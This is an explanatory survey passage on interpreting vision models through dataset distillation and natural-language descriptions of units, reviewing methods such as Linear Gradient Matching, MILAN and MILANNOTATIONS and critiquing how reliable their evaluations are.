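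Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a model, not to confirm a hypothesis, and advise against relying on them to audit a model that someone else has trained. An auditor should instead test the model on photographs of whatever its trainer might be hiding; for example, a few pictures of rifles would have exposed the weapon detector.

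## Distilling a training set into a few synthetic images

Dataset distillation searches for a few synthetic images that can stand in for a whole training set, whereas activation maximisation searches for an image that excites part of a trained model. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task, partly to make training faster and partly to study training data. A network trained on only ten synthetic images recognised handwritten digits with 94% accuracy, compared with 99% for the full set of 60,000. If ten images hold most of what the network needs, a viewer might hope to see in them what matters in the whole set.

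### Two nested optimisations

The inner optimisation is ordinary training, except that the network sees only the synthetic images. The outer optimisation measures how badly the trained network does on the real images and changes the synthetic ones to reduce that loss. If *S* is the synthetic set, *R* the real set and *θ*₀ the network's starting weights, the simplest version chooses *S* to minimise

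ℓ(*R*, *θ*₁), where *θ*₁ = *θ*₀ − *η*∇ℓ(*S*, *θ*₀).

Here ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step. The procedure is:

1. Fill the synthetic images with random values and give each a fixed class label.
2. Choose starting weights and train the network on the synthetic images for one or more steps.
3. Measure the trained network's loss on a batch of real images.
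4. Calculate how a small change to each synthetic pixel would have changed that loss, and adjust the pixels to lower it. Wang and colleagues adjust the learning rate in the same way.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 is expensive because the calculation has to run backwards through all the training in step 2.

A model with a single weight shows why the results may look strange. Suppose the model multiplies its input by a weight *w*, and in the real data the output is always three times the input, so the correct weight is 3. The only synthetic example has a fixed label of 1, and the optimiser adjusts its input *x*. If *w* starts at 0, the learning rate is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, one training step moves *w* to *x*, so the best input is 3. The pair (3, 1) gives the model the correct weight even though an input of 3 has an output of 9 in the real data. The same pair fails from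 any other starting weight; from *w* = 1, for example, the step moves the weight to −5. For the example to work from every starting weight, the input has to be 1/3 and the learning rate 9, and the pair (1/3, 1) does follow the rule in the real data.

Wang and colleagues saw something similar with images. When they optimised for one set of starting weights, the distilled images often looked like random noise, because they encoded information about those weights as well as the data. Drawing new starting weights each time often produced images with recognisable features of each class, but networks trained on these images were less accurate, reaching only 80% even with 100 images of digits.

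Photographs are harder to distill than digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with fixed starting weights reached 54% accuracy after training on 100 distilled images, compared with 80% for the full training set.

### Matching gradients, features or trajectories

Later methods replace the post-training loss with an objective that is easier to optimise. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the three main alternatives.

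Gradient matching requires the synthetic images of a class to push the weights in the same direction as the real images of that class:

minimise *D*(∇ℓ(*S*, *θ*), ∇ℓ(*R*, *θ*)),

where *D* measures the difference between two gradients. It compares single training steps, so the calculation doesn't have to run back through a long training.

Distribution matching does not use the training steps at all. It compares the activations *φ* that the two sets produce near the end of a randomly initialised network:

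minimise MMD(*φ*(*S*), *φ*(*R*)).

This is the same maximum mean discrepancy that MMD-critic uses to select prototypes, but here the optimiser changes pixels instead of choosing photographs.

For trajectory matching, researchers first train a network on real data and record its weights along the way. Let *a* be the weights at one recorded point and *b* the weights some steps later. The method starts a network at *a*, trains it on the synthetic images for a few steps to reach weights *s*, and compares *s* with *b*:

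minimise ‖*s* − *b*‖² / ‖*a* − *b*‖².

If *a* and *b* are 10 units apart and training on the synthetic images ends 2 units from *b*, the ratio is 0.04. A ratio of 0 would mean the synthetic images had reproduced that stretch of real training exactly.

### What networks learn from distilled images

Yang and colleagues tested what kind of information distilled images contain, using four distilled versions of CIFAR-10, each with ten images per class. Three came from the methods above, and the fourth came from BPTT (backpropagation through time), a version of the original nested optimisation.

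Networks trained on real photographs recognised all the BPTT and trajectory-matching images and about 70–80% of the others, so the distilled images contain genuine features of their classes. But they are poor substitutes for photographs in training. Adding 2 to 50 real photographs to the ten distilled images of each class could lower accuracy, whereas adding more photographs to a set of ten real ones raised it considerably.

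Real pixels have values between 0 and 1, but distilled pixels can fall outside this range. When Yang and colleagues clipped the BPTT images to the valid range, the accuracy of a network trained on them fell from 58% to 44%. A screen can't display values outside the range, so a viewer sees at best a clipped or rescaled version of the images the network learned from.

The images also seem to hold mainly what a network learns early in training. Yang and colleagues compared each network trained on distilled images with two other kinds of network of about the same accuracy. One kind had trained for a long time on a small random sample of the real data, between 0.5% and 5%. The other had trained on all the real data but stopped early, after 35 to 130 steps depending on the accuracy to be matched. For all four distillation methods, the predictions of the network trained on distilled images matched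 those of the early-stopped network more often than those of the networks trained on small samples.

Two further experiments support this. In the first, a network learning from real photographs stopped getting better at recognising the distilled images after about 150 steps, although it was still improving on real test photographs. In the second, the loss on the distilled images soon became so flat for BPTT and trajectory matching that further training on them would hardly have changed the network, but the results for the other two methods were inconclusive. The distilled images therefore probably lack the patterns that a network learns late in training.

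### Tracing distilled images to real photographs

Yang and colleagues found that looking at a distilled image gave little insight into what it contained, so they measured its effect on real photographs instead. The influence of a distilled image *d* on a test photograph *t* is

*I*(*d*, *t*) = ℓ(*t*, *θ* without *d*) − ℓ(*t*, *θ*),

where *θ* stands for the weights after training on all the distilled images, and "*θ* without *d*" for the weights after training on all of them except *d*. If the loss on a photograph of a car is 0.9 without *d* and 0.4 with it, the influence is 0.5, and *d* helped the network to classify that photograph. Influence functions usually estimate this effect, because retraining a network once for every image in a large dataset would take far too long. With only 100 distilled images, Yang and colleagues could retrain the network each time and calculate the influence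 exactly.

The photographs most strongly influenced by a distilled image often shared an attribute besides their class. Yang and colleagues asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe the object and background in the real photographs. They listed the attributes that recurred in its answers for the most strongly influenced photographs, then checked how well each distilled image's influence scores separated photographs with an attribute from those without it. Two BPTT images and one trajectory-matching image were strongly associated with yellow cars. Another BPTT image was associated with cars in car parks and garages, and others with parked planes, jets in the sky, or frogs against muddy or dark backgrounds.

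The influence scores are fairly reliable. They correlated strongly between training runs with different random seeds, and they stayed similar when Yang and colleagues replaced the other 99 distilled images with 100 real ones. The descriptions are less reliable, because the attributes came from the same test photographs later used to score them, and the best of 100 distilled images will match many attributes fairly well by chance. Networks trained on BPTT images classified yellow cars better than those trained on distribution-matching images, but they were more accurate in general. Some images had no single meaning. For example, one distilled aeroplane influenced predictions for both airliners over the ocean and red biplanes.

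A person identified the yellow car by working out, with help from LLaVA, what a set of real photographs had in common. The photographs were found by tracing the distilled image's influence, and nobody saw a yellow car in the distilled image itself. Choosing photographs by visual resemblance would not have been reliable, because a photograph's similarity to a distilled image correlated only weakly with how much that image influenced it.

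### One image per class for a pretrained encoder

Small networks trained from scratch are no longer typical of computer vision. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, start with a large network that has already learned general visual features. They keep this network, the encoder, fixed and train only a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes each class score as a weighted sum of the encoder's features. Their method, Linear Gradient Matching, learns one synthetic image per class:

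1. Make several copies of each synthetic image, usually ten, and randomly flip, crop and add noise to them.
2. Run the copies and an equal number of real images through the encoder.
3. Draw random weights *W* for the linear probe and compute its classification loss on each set.
4. Compute the gradient *g* of each loss with respect to *W*, and compare the two directions using 1 − cos(*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ), where *s* stands for synthetic and *r* for real. This is 0 when the gradients point the same way.
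5. Trace this value back through the encoder to the pixels, adjust them to lower it, and repeat with new random weights, 5,000 times in all.

The method stores each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to 256 × 256. It optimises the coarsest layer first and adds a finer one every 200 steps. It squeezes the sum into the valid range of pixel values, so viewers can see the image the probe learned from.

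These choices affect both how the pictures look and how well they work. Without the random changes in step 1, average accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 87.2% to 68.6%, and the images turned into blobs of colour. Storing plain pixels instead of layers filled the images with fine patterns. Cazenavette and colleagues also separate colours, as Olah and colleagues do for feature visualisation. Leaving this out gave a distilled pineapple far too much blue but reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. As with other synthesised pictures, some of the appearance comes from the constraints rather than the encoder.

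The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. MoCo-v3, like DINOv2, was trained on images alone, and EVA-02 is another pretrained vision transformer.

| Images used to train the probe | CLIP | DINOv2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distilled image per class | 63.0% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 63.2% |
| Real image closest to the class average | 53.9% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 57.4% |
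| Real image closest to the distilled image | 38.8% | 67.7% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| One random real image per class | 31.7% | 50.3% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| All 1.3 million real images | 78.7% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.5% |

One distilled image per class works very well when the encoder already supplies the features. The third row shows that explaining a distilled image with the most similar photograph can mislead. With CLIP, replacing each distilled image with that photograph lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, so the photograph lacks much of what made the distilled image useful.

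Distilled images are also not typical of their classes. Cazenavette and colleagues plotted the features of ten kinds of fruit and found that most distilled images lay at the edge of their class's cluster or outside it. Xia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, offer an explanation. A probe with small random weights gives every class almost the same probability. With *C* classes, the gradient for one class then reduces to

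((*C* − 1)/*C*²) × (average features of the other classes − average features of this class).

Matching gradients therefore means matching how each class differs from the rest. Suppose taxis average 1.0 for a "wheel" feature and 0.8 for "yellow", while other vehicles average 1.0 and 0.1. The differences are 0 and 0.7. The distilled taxi has to be yellower than the other distilled vehicles, but it only has to match them on "wheel", so none of the images needs to show wheels. A viewer who saw no wheels might wrongly conclude that the encoder ignores them.

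The contrast with other classes matters less than one would expect from the formula. When Xia and colleagues distilled images with CLIP and matched only each class's own average, accuracy across encoders was 79.4% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 81.5% when they matched the full difference. On the ten kinds of fruit, ignoring the other classes worked slightly better.

### What the images suggest about encoders

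Each encoder produces distilled images in its own style. Cazenavette and colleagues argue that these images can predict how similar two encoders are. To measure similarity independently, they found each photograph's nearest neighbours in both encoders' features and calculated the share in common. This share was 0.39 for DINOv2 and EVA-02, but only 0.18 for CLIP and MoCo-v3. They then distilled images with one encoder and used another encoder's features to give each test photograph the class of its nearest distilled image. Normalised accuracy was 95.5% for DINOv2's images with EVA-02 and 46.6% for CLIP's images with MoCo-v3. Across all twelve combinations, the two measures correlate at about 0.83.

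This is good evidence that distilled images transfer best between similar encoders, though the sample of four encoders is small. It is weaker evidence that the pictures work as explanations. The claim that people can see the similarity rests on the researchers' own impression of the styles, and comparing nearest neighbours reveals the similarity without any distillation.

Their experiment with misleading backgrounds comes closer to an explanation. In the training images of Spawrious, a dataset designed for this purpose, bulldogs always appear in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds in mountains and labradors in snow. The test images pair the breeds with different backgrounds. A probe trained on all the training images reached 78.1% accuracy with DINOv2 but only 35.8% with MoCo-v3; guessing would give 25%. The images distilled with DINOv2 showed abstract but recognisable dogs. Those distilled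 with MoCo-v3 showed the backgrounds clearly but almost nothing recognisable as a dog.

The pictures suggest a specific cause for MoCo-v3's failure, which its accuracy alone does not. But Cazenavette and colleagues already knew which encoder had failed when they interpreted the pictures, and they chose the best and worst of the four encoders. CLIP and EVA-02, which both reached about 50%, would have been a harder test because their pictures would presumably show some dog and some background.

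Cazenavette and colleagues also distilled images of a kind that the encoder had not been trained on. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, was suitable because it was trained only on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of real-world photographs. They used it to distil ArtBench, a collection of artworks in ten styles, into one image per style. To check for copying, they compared each distilled image with the nearest real artwork in DINO's feature space. For Realism, Renaissance and Romanticism, the nearest artworks were black and white while the distilled images were colourful, so the method had not just reproduced them. They conclude from the distilled images that DINO generalises remarkably well beyond its training data, but the accuracy of a probe trained on those images would have been a more direct test.

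### Successors in 2026

Most of the later methods aim for speed and accuracy. Linear Gradient Matching loads thousands of photographs at every step, whereas Xia and colleagues compute the average features of each class once. On 100 ImageNet classes, this cut memory use from 165 to 16 gigabytes and distillation time from 80 to 18 minutes, with similar accuracy. They describe their images as clearer but do not use them to investigate the encoders.

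Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*, return to the original nested objective. Only the linear probe needs training, and a formula gives its best weights at once:

*W* = *X*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ + *λI*)⁻¹*Y*,

where *X* holds the features of the synthetic images, *Y* holds their labels, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* discourages large weights. The method measures this probe's loss on real images and adjusts the synthetic pixels to reduce it. On ImageNet with DINOv2, it ran about 14 times faster than Linear Gradient Matching and was about equally accurate. Its images are highly textured and don't resemble photographs, which Peng and colleagues consider unsurprising, since they optimise for accuracy and not for realism. They also use Spawrious, but only to measure accuracy.

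In *Scaling Dataset Distillation to Large Vision–Language Models with Language–Label Mixing*, the same group (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two large vision–language models, Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-VL2. With Qwen3-VL, one synthetic image per class gave 92.4% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 94.3% for all the real images. They remark that Qwen3-VL's images contain dense patterns related to the class, while DeepSeek-VL2's tend to show single objects in something like a scene, but they do not test what this reveals about either model. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) lists the lack of interpretability among the field's open challenges.

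One successor does keep the interest in interpretation. Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Distillation via Drifting*, drop the classification objective and try to represent the full variety of each class. At every step, a synthetic image with features *x* moves in the direction

*V*(*x*) = average of (*y* − *x*) over real images *y* − average of (*x*′ − *x*) over other synthetic images *x*′.

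Both averages give more weight to nearby images. The real images attract each synthetic image and the other synthetic images repel it, until the forces cancel. The repulsion stops the synthetic images from resembling one another, as the last term of MMD-critic's formula does for prototypes.

The resulting images cover much more of each class than those from earlier methods that also started from noise. A real test image counts as covered if some synthetic image, or a crop of one, is at least as close to it as its fifth-nearest real neighbour. With ten images per class, drifting in DINOv3's features covered 77.0% of ImageNet's test images, as measured with a different encoder. The earlier methods covered at most 9.7%.

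The drifting study compares ten distilled images of monarch butterflies from each of seven encoders. CLIP's images look murky, with poorly defined backgrounds. They also cover the least real data on average when coverage is measured with the other encoders. This low coverage gives the visual impression some support, although a sharp image can also cover little. The suggested cause, that CLIP's features are entangled with text, is only a guess.

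### Explaining a dataset or explaining a model

Wang and colleagues wanted to learn about training data, whereas the work on pretrained encoders uses distilled images to learn about models. The images depend on both, so a single set can't show whether the data or the model caused a given feature. For example, the forests in MoCo-v3's distilled bulldogs reflect both a coincidence in Spawrious and MoCo-v3's tendency to pick it up. Comparing encoders on the same data helps separate the two influences, because DINOv2's recognisable dogs show that the data alone did not determine the result. To learn about data, a researcher would instead keep the encoder fixed and compare datasets.

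Distilled images can retain coincidences in the data even when the method is meant to summarise the data faithfully. In *Dataset Distillation via Vision-Language Category Prototype*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2025) note that fish and green plants often appear together in distilled images. To give the images more sensible content, they use LLaVA to describe the real photographs and then pass representative descriptions to an image generator, so the text helps make the images rather than explain them.

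Testing distilled images with other encoders shows roughly how much they reflect the encoder that produced them. Images that Peng and colleagues distilled with Qwen3-VL gave an average accuracy of 50.6% with four other encoders, while randomly chosen photographs gave 65.2%. Much of the distilled images' content is therefore useful only with Qwen3-VL. This is a serious fault in a summary of a dataset. It might be acceptable in an explanation of Qwen3-VL if people could understand the content, but that content may be mostly patterns that mean nothing to them.

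Distillation also doesn't directly explain a classifier that someone has already trained. Linear Gradient Matching uses the encoder and the training data, but its probe has random weights. A hospital that distilled its X-rays this way would learn something about which patterns a new classifier could pick up from them, but not which of those patterns its existing classifier relies on.

There seems to be no published test of whether distilled images help people understand a dataset or a model. The researchers judged the images themselves, often knowing how the encoders had performed. Spawrious would suit a fairer test. Participants would see images distilled with several encoders, but not the encoders' accuracies, and predict which encoders will fail when the backgrounds change.

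## Putting the pictures into words

Two people can look at the same nine pictures of yellow cars and disagree about what the unit detects without noticing. One may conclude that it detects yellow, and the other that it detects cars. Once they write their conclusions down, they can see that they disagree and test both conclusions.

### What a description adds

Anyone can check a written description against images that its author never saw. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, give a simple way to score one. They worked with text, but the idea carries over to images. Take two collections, such as images that activate a unit and images that don't, and draw one item from each at random. The score is the share of such pairs in which the description is truer of the item from the activating collection, with ties counting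 as half. For a description that is simply true or false of each image, this works out as

score = ½ + ½(*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *p*₁ is the share of activating images that fit the description and *p*₀ is the share of other images that fit it.

Suppose a unit responds to a yellow car, a lemon, a canary and a yellow raincoat, but not to a red car, a grey car, a tree or a dog. The description "yellow" fits all the activating images and none of the others, so it scores 1. "Cars" fits one activating image and two non-activating ones, so it scores 0.375, which is worse than guessing.

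Researchers can also search and count descriptions, which is impractical with thousands of sheets of photographs. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained a program called MILAN on descriptions written by people, then used it to describe units in other networks. They searched its output for words such as "face" and "nose" to find units that respond to human faces. They found 213 in models trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 142 in models trained on copies with the faces blurred, so blurring evidently reduced face detection without removing it.

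In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner. The descriptions of 300 of its 1,024 units mentioned text, words or letters. On test photographs with random class names printed on them, the classifier was 58.8% accurate, and removing 13 of the text units raised this by 4.9 percentage points. They used these misleading photographs to decide how many units to remove; when they decided without them, the gain was 3.1 points.

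Words can be ambiguous too. Hernandez and colleagues present a unit described as responding to animals and vehicles. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier labeled the image "amphibian". They treat this as an animal class, but in ImageNet "amphibian" means an amphibious vehicle.

### Hue, shape or texture

A single patch can be as ambiguous as a set of photographs. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues give the example of a ProtoPNet prototype that shows the head of a white pelican. The classifier might be looking for a white neck, an orange beak or a beak of that shape. To find out, they alter one property of an image at a time and measure how much its similarity to the prototype falls:

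- for contrast, they blend the image with a uniform grey;
- for saturation, they blend it with its own greyscale version;
- for hue, they shift all the colours, so that a blue bird turns purple;
- for shape, they warp the image along waves;
- for texture, they smooth away fine detail but keep the outlines.

They adjust the strength of these changes so that each moves the network's representation of the training images by the same distance on average. Otherwise, hue might seem more important than shape only because they had changed it more.

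If *g* is the similarity between an image and the prototype, and *ĝ* is the similarity after the change, the property's importance for that image is *g* − *ĝ*. Its importance for the prototype in general is a weighted average over the training images:

Σ (*g* − *ĝ*)*g* / Σ *g*.

The weights matter because most images don't contain the prototype's pattern, so their similarity to it is already low and changing the image has little effect on it. Suppose three images have similarities of 4, 4 and 0.5, which fall by 2, 1 and 0 when the hue changes. The plain average of the drops is 1, but the average weighted by the original similarities is 1.41.

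The method exposed some prototypes that people would probably misread. One patch of red webbed feet looked like a detector for swimming birds, but hue mattered much more than shape, and the best matches from other species also had red feet. Another patch seemed to show a red eye, yet hue mattered little, and the best matches were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes for the white pelican looked much alike to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. Naming the characteristic that matters to the model, such as hue, helps to close the semantic gap between what people and models find similar, because viewers can't identify it from the patch alone.

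The checks on other species are encouraging, but Nauta and colleagues had no independent record of what each prototype detects. They report that the scores do not differ significantly between training and test images, yet the p-values they give are very small, which would normally mean that the scores differ. They also acknowledge that the changes overlap, since smoothing a texture can blur a shape. The method covers only the properties on its list. If a classifier relied on traces of JPEG compression, it might appear to be sensitive to texture, and a reader would then assume that it was responding to feathers.

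### Several meanings, and meanings that change with the dataset

Some units don't have a single meaning. One unit in Hernandez and colleagues' study responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, which look somewhat alike but are otherwise unrelated. A description that mentions only dogs would fit many of the unit's top images but still be wrong about the unit. These mixed units may matter less to the model's answers, since removing units whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words reduced a classifier's accuracy less than removing random units did.

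A unit can also seem to have one clear meaning because the probe dataset is narrow. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in a language model, using sentences instead of images. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people handling objects, such as taking a business card from a pocket. Each set looked coherent, so anyone who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron had a single meaning.

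To see how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences, each from one of four datasets. A set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or sentences chosen at random. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences had been chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those with randomly chosen sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

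Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced clear patterns in their top examples as often as single neurons did. This is the most troubling result because people usually take such a pattern as a sign that the model has devoted the unit to it. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so changing the dataset brings in different neighbours. The number of patterns found depended on the annotator too, with one finding an average of 0.56 per set and another 1.6.

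The study also found that some words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose in all four datasets, which suggests that some directions have a stable meaning. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), also about language models, argues that neurons that predict one particular next word are likely to behave consistently, and that consistent behaviour is more convincing when the probe dataset is diverse. It concedes that the illusion could remain if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

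Vision models have at least a related problem. When Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the probe dataset, they obtained very different labels for about half of a classifier's neurons. There seems to be no equally thorough test with random directions in a vision model, so for now it is safest to include random directions as a control.

### Features without a name

One objection to describing the pictures in words is that some features have no name. People can recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to say how, and a description of such a feature leaves out part of what the pictures showed.

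Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested this objection experimentally in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. They used groups of ImageNet photographs formed by SeLa and MoCo, two methods that learn without labels, with 3,000 groups from each. Participants saw ten photographs from a group and then chose which of two new photographs belonged to it. Other participants made the same choice after reading a short description written by a person, without seeing the ten photographs. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

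A group's purity is 1 if all its photographs have the same ImageNet label, and falls towards 0 as the labels become more mixed. The table compares groups with low, medium and high purity, as well as ordinary ImageNet classes, which were described by their class names.

| Groups | Purity | Correct after seeing ten photographs | Correct after reading a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 84.2% |
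| SeLa | 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| SeLa | 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| MoCo | 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| MoCo | 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| MoCo | 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| ImageNet classes | – | 99.0% | 95.6% |

The objection is partly right, because photographs usually worked slightly better than words, and clearly better for the most mixed MoCo groups. But people could describe most groups well enough for someone else to recognise them, including groups that match no ImageNet label. One group showed beach volleyball and another indoor volleyball, a distinction that ImageNet doesn't make. Words sometimes worked better, as when the photographs in a group are all blurry or grainy. Viewers who see ten examples look for a common object, but the description "low quality photo" lets them recognise the group at once.

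These scores are high because the wrong photograph usually looked nothing like the group, which made it easy to rule out. When Laina and colleagues took the wrong photograph from the most similar other group, participants who had seen the ten photographs were right only 55–75% of the time. They report no such test for descriptions, although a missing word would matter most when the groups are similar.

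People may also agree that certain pictures belong together but disagree on what to call the group, as the participants in the tests of ACE did. This is a reason to keep the pictures beside the description. The description is still needed, because someone who can't put a pattern into words can't easily tell a colleague what evidence would count against it.

### How people described 20,000 units

The best-known collection of human descriptions is MILANNOTATIONS, which Hernandez and colleagues gathered to train MILAN. It covers about 20,000 units from seven models, and three people described each unit. Six of the models are two versions each of the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet152 and the image generator BigGAN, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The seventh is the vision transformer DINO.

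Annotators on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 15 images that most activated a unit, with the most active regions highlighted. Their task was to summarise, in one sentence, everything inside the highlighted regions. They were told that the regions "might show several different things" and that they should not mention the highlighting. To qualify, workers had to choose the best description for each of two units from another network. They also needed at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more on the site. Each description took about 30 seconds and earned $0.08.

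This design suits units with several meanings because annotators don't have to pick one. But they described only the images from one probe dataset that activated the unit most, and saw none that activated it moderately or not at all. Hernandez and colleagues call such descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

BERTScore measured how well the three people agreed. It uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers, then matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. Identical texts score 1.

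| Model | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DINO | 0.23 | – |

Agreement was low for every model, and lowest for the ResNet152 trained on scenes. Some of the disagreement is only apparent. For one unit, the three descriptions were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three people probably noticed the same pattern, but one named the objects and the others described their shape. For another unit, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". These differences matter more, because only "long, thin objects" predicts a response to a pencil.

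The wording changed with depth in a way that fits what researchers believe about these networks. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives made up 24.3% of the words for the first layer and 10.2% for the fifth, while nouns rose from 37.5% to 46.0%. Annotators were describing colours and textures early in the network and objects later. BigGAN works in the other direction, from an abstract code to a finished picture, and adjectives rose from 7.8% in its first layer to 22.8% in its last. The annotators had no instructions to vary their style by layer, so this is good evidence that their descriptions reflect real differences between units, even though individual descriptions are unreliable.

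### One word that beat every method

MILANNOTATIONS seems ideal for testing programs that describe units. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) used it in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* to compare their program, Describe-and-Dissect, with two others, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. They chose 103 units of ResNet152 for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. They measured how close each program's descriptions were to the human ones with BERTScore and two cosine scores. For the cosine scores, a model turns each whole text into one list of numbers, and the score is the cosine between two lists. One score uses CLIP and the other uses a language model called MPNet.

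As a baseline, they gave every unit the same description, "depictions". On average, this beat all three programs on all three scores.

| Compared with the human descriptions | CLIP | MPNet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| "Depictions" for every unit | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
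| Human descriptions with one another | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

Bai and colleagues blame noise in the annotations and conclude that the annotations shouldn't be used to rank methods. The annotations are certainly noisy, but the bottom two rows of the table also cast doubt on the scores. By the MPNet score, "depictions" was about twice as close to the human descriptions as they were to one another, so a careful fourth annotator would probably have scored lower than "depictions" too. The scores also rank the programs inconsistently. CLIP-Dissect is the worst of the three programs on two scores and the best on the other.

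Averaging gives vague answers an advantage. If the lists for two descriptions are at right angles, their cosine is 0, but a text whose list lies halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with both. A word as general as "depictions" may lie in the middle of everything people write about pictures. If so, it scores higher than specific descriptions whenever the annotators disagree, even when each of them is right in a different way.

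The scores are more useful when the reference answer is clear. On the final layer of another classifier, where each unit has a known class, Describe-and-Dissect's MPNet score was 0.459 and MILAN's was 0.279. This supports Bai and colleagues' view that the annotations are part of the problem. But they do not report a score for "depictions" on that layer, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

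Another weakness of BERTScore is that its values bunch together. Zhong and colleagues compared descriptions from several versions of their system with descriptions written by people. The best version scored 0.930 and the worst 0.899, but when they compared the texts by hand, the best version had produced a description similar to the human one for 76% of the tasks and the worst for only 7%. The scores of about 0.85 in Bai and colleagues' table and about 0.2 in Hernandez and colleagues' are also not comparable. The gap is too wide to come from the choice of units, and is probably there because Hernandez and colleagues used a rescaled version of the score.

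### Asking for less than a full description

Other researchers have asked people narrower questions, which makes the answers easier to compare. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) showed people sets of 100 images, each set synthesised by a generator network to activate one unit of AlexNet. People were asked whether the images in a set had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was. Five or six people judged each of 3,299 units.

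In the two hidden layers tested, at least 80% of the judges saw a common object for fewer than 5% of units. In the output layer, where each unit represents a class, they did so for 59.3% of units. When most judges saw an object, they agreed on its name 80–90% of the time in the hidden layers and 96.5% of the time in the output layer.

This seems to contradict MILANNOTATIONS, where annotators described every unit they saw, including units in AlexNet. But Gale and colleagues told participants to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. Their result shows that few hidden units produce pictures of a recognisable object, but people may still be able to describe the rest.

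A description of a unit's top images can be far from a description of the unit itself. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) argued that networks develop units that detect objects, and counted a unit as a detector if people gave the same label to more than 75% of its 60 top images. Gale and colleagues applied a similar rule to a unit in AlexNet. Of its 60 top images, 59 were monarch butterflies, so almost anyone would have called it a monarch detector. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. Of the images above the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% were not monarchs. This is partly because fewer than 2 in 1,000 images in the dataset showed a monarch. Even so, "monarch butterfly" is the wrong description of the unit, which probably responds to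 some pattern that monarchs often have.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to sort features instead of naming them. A feature is "core" for a class if it is always part of the object, and "spurious" if it only tends to appear with it, like fingers in photographs of plasters. For each class, they chose the five features that contributed most to its score on average, taken from the last layer before the class scores in a classifier trained to resist adversarial noise.

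Workers saw the five images that most activated a feature, each with a heatmap and an altered copy in which an optimiser had strengthened the feature. They also saw the class's name, its definition and three example photographs. They judged whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason and rated their confidence. Five workers assessed each feature, and the majority decided.

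The extra pictures removed some of the ambiguity. For one feature, the photographs showed ground, water and sky, and the heatmap marked the ground. For another, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. The wires were more prominent in the altered copy, so the feature evidently responded to them.

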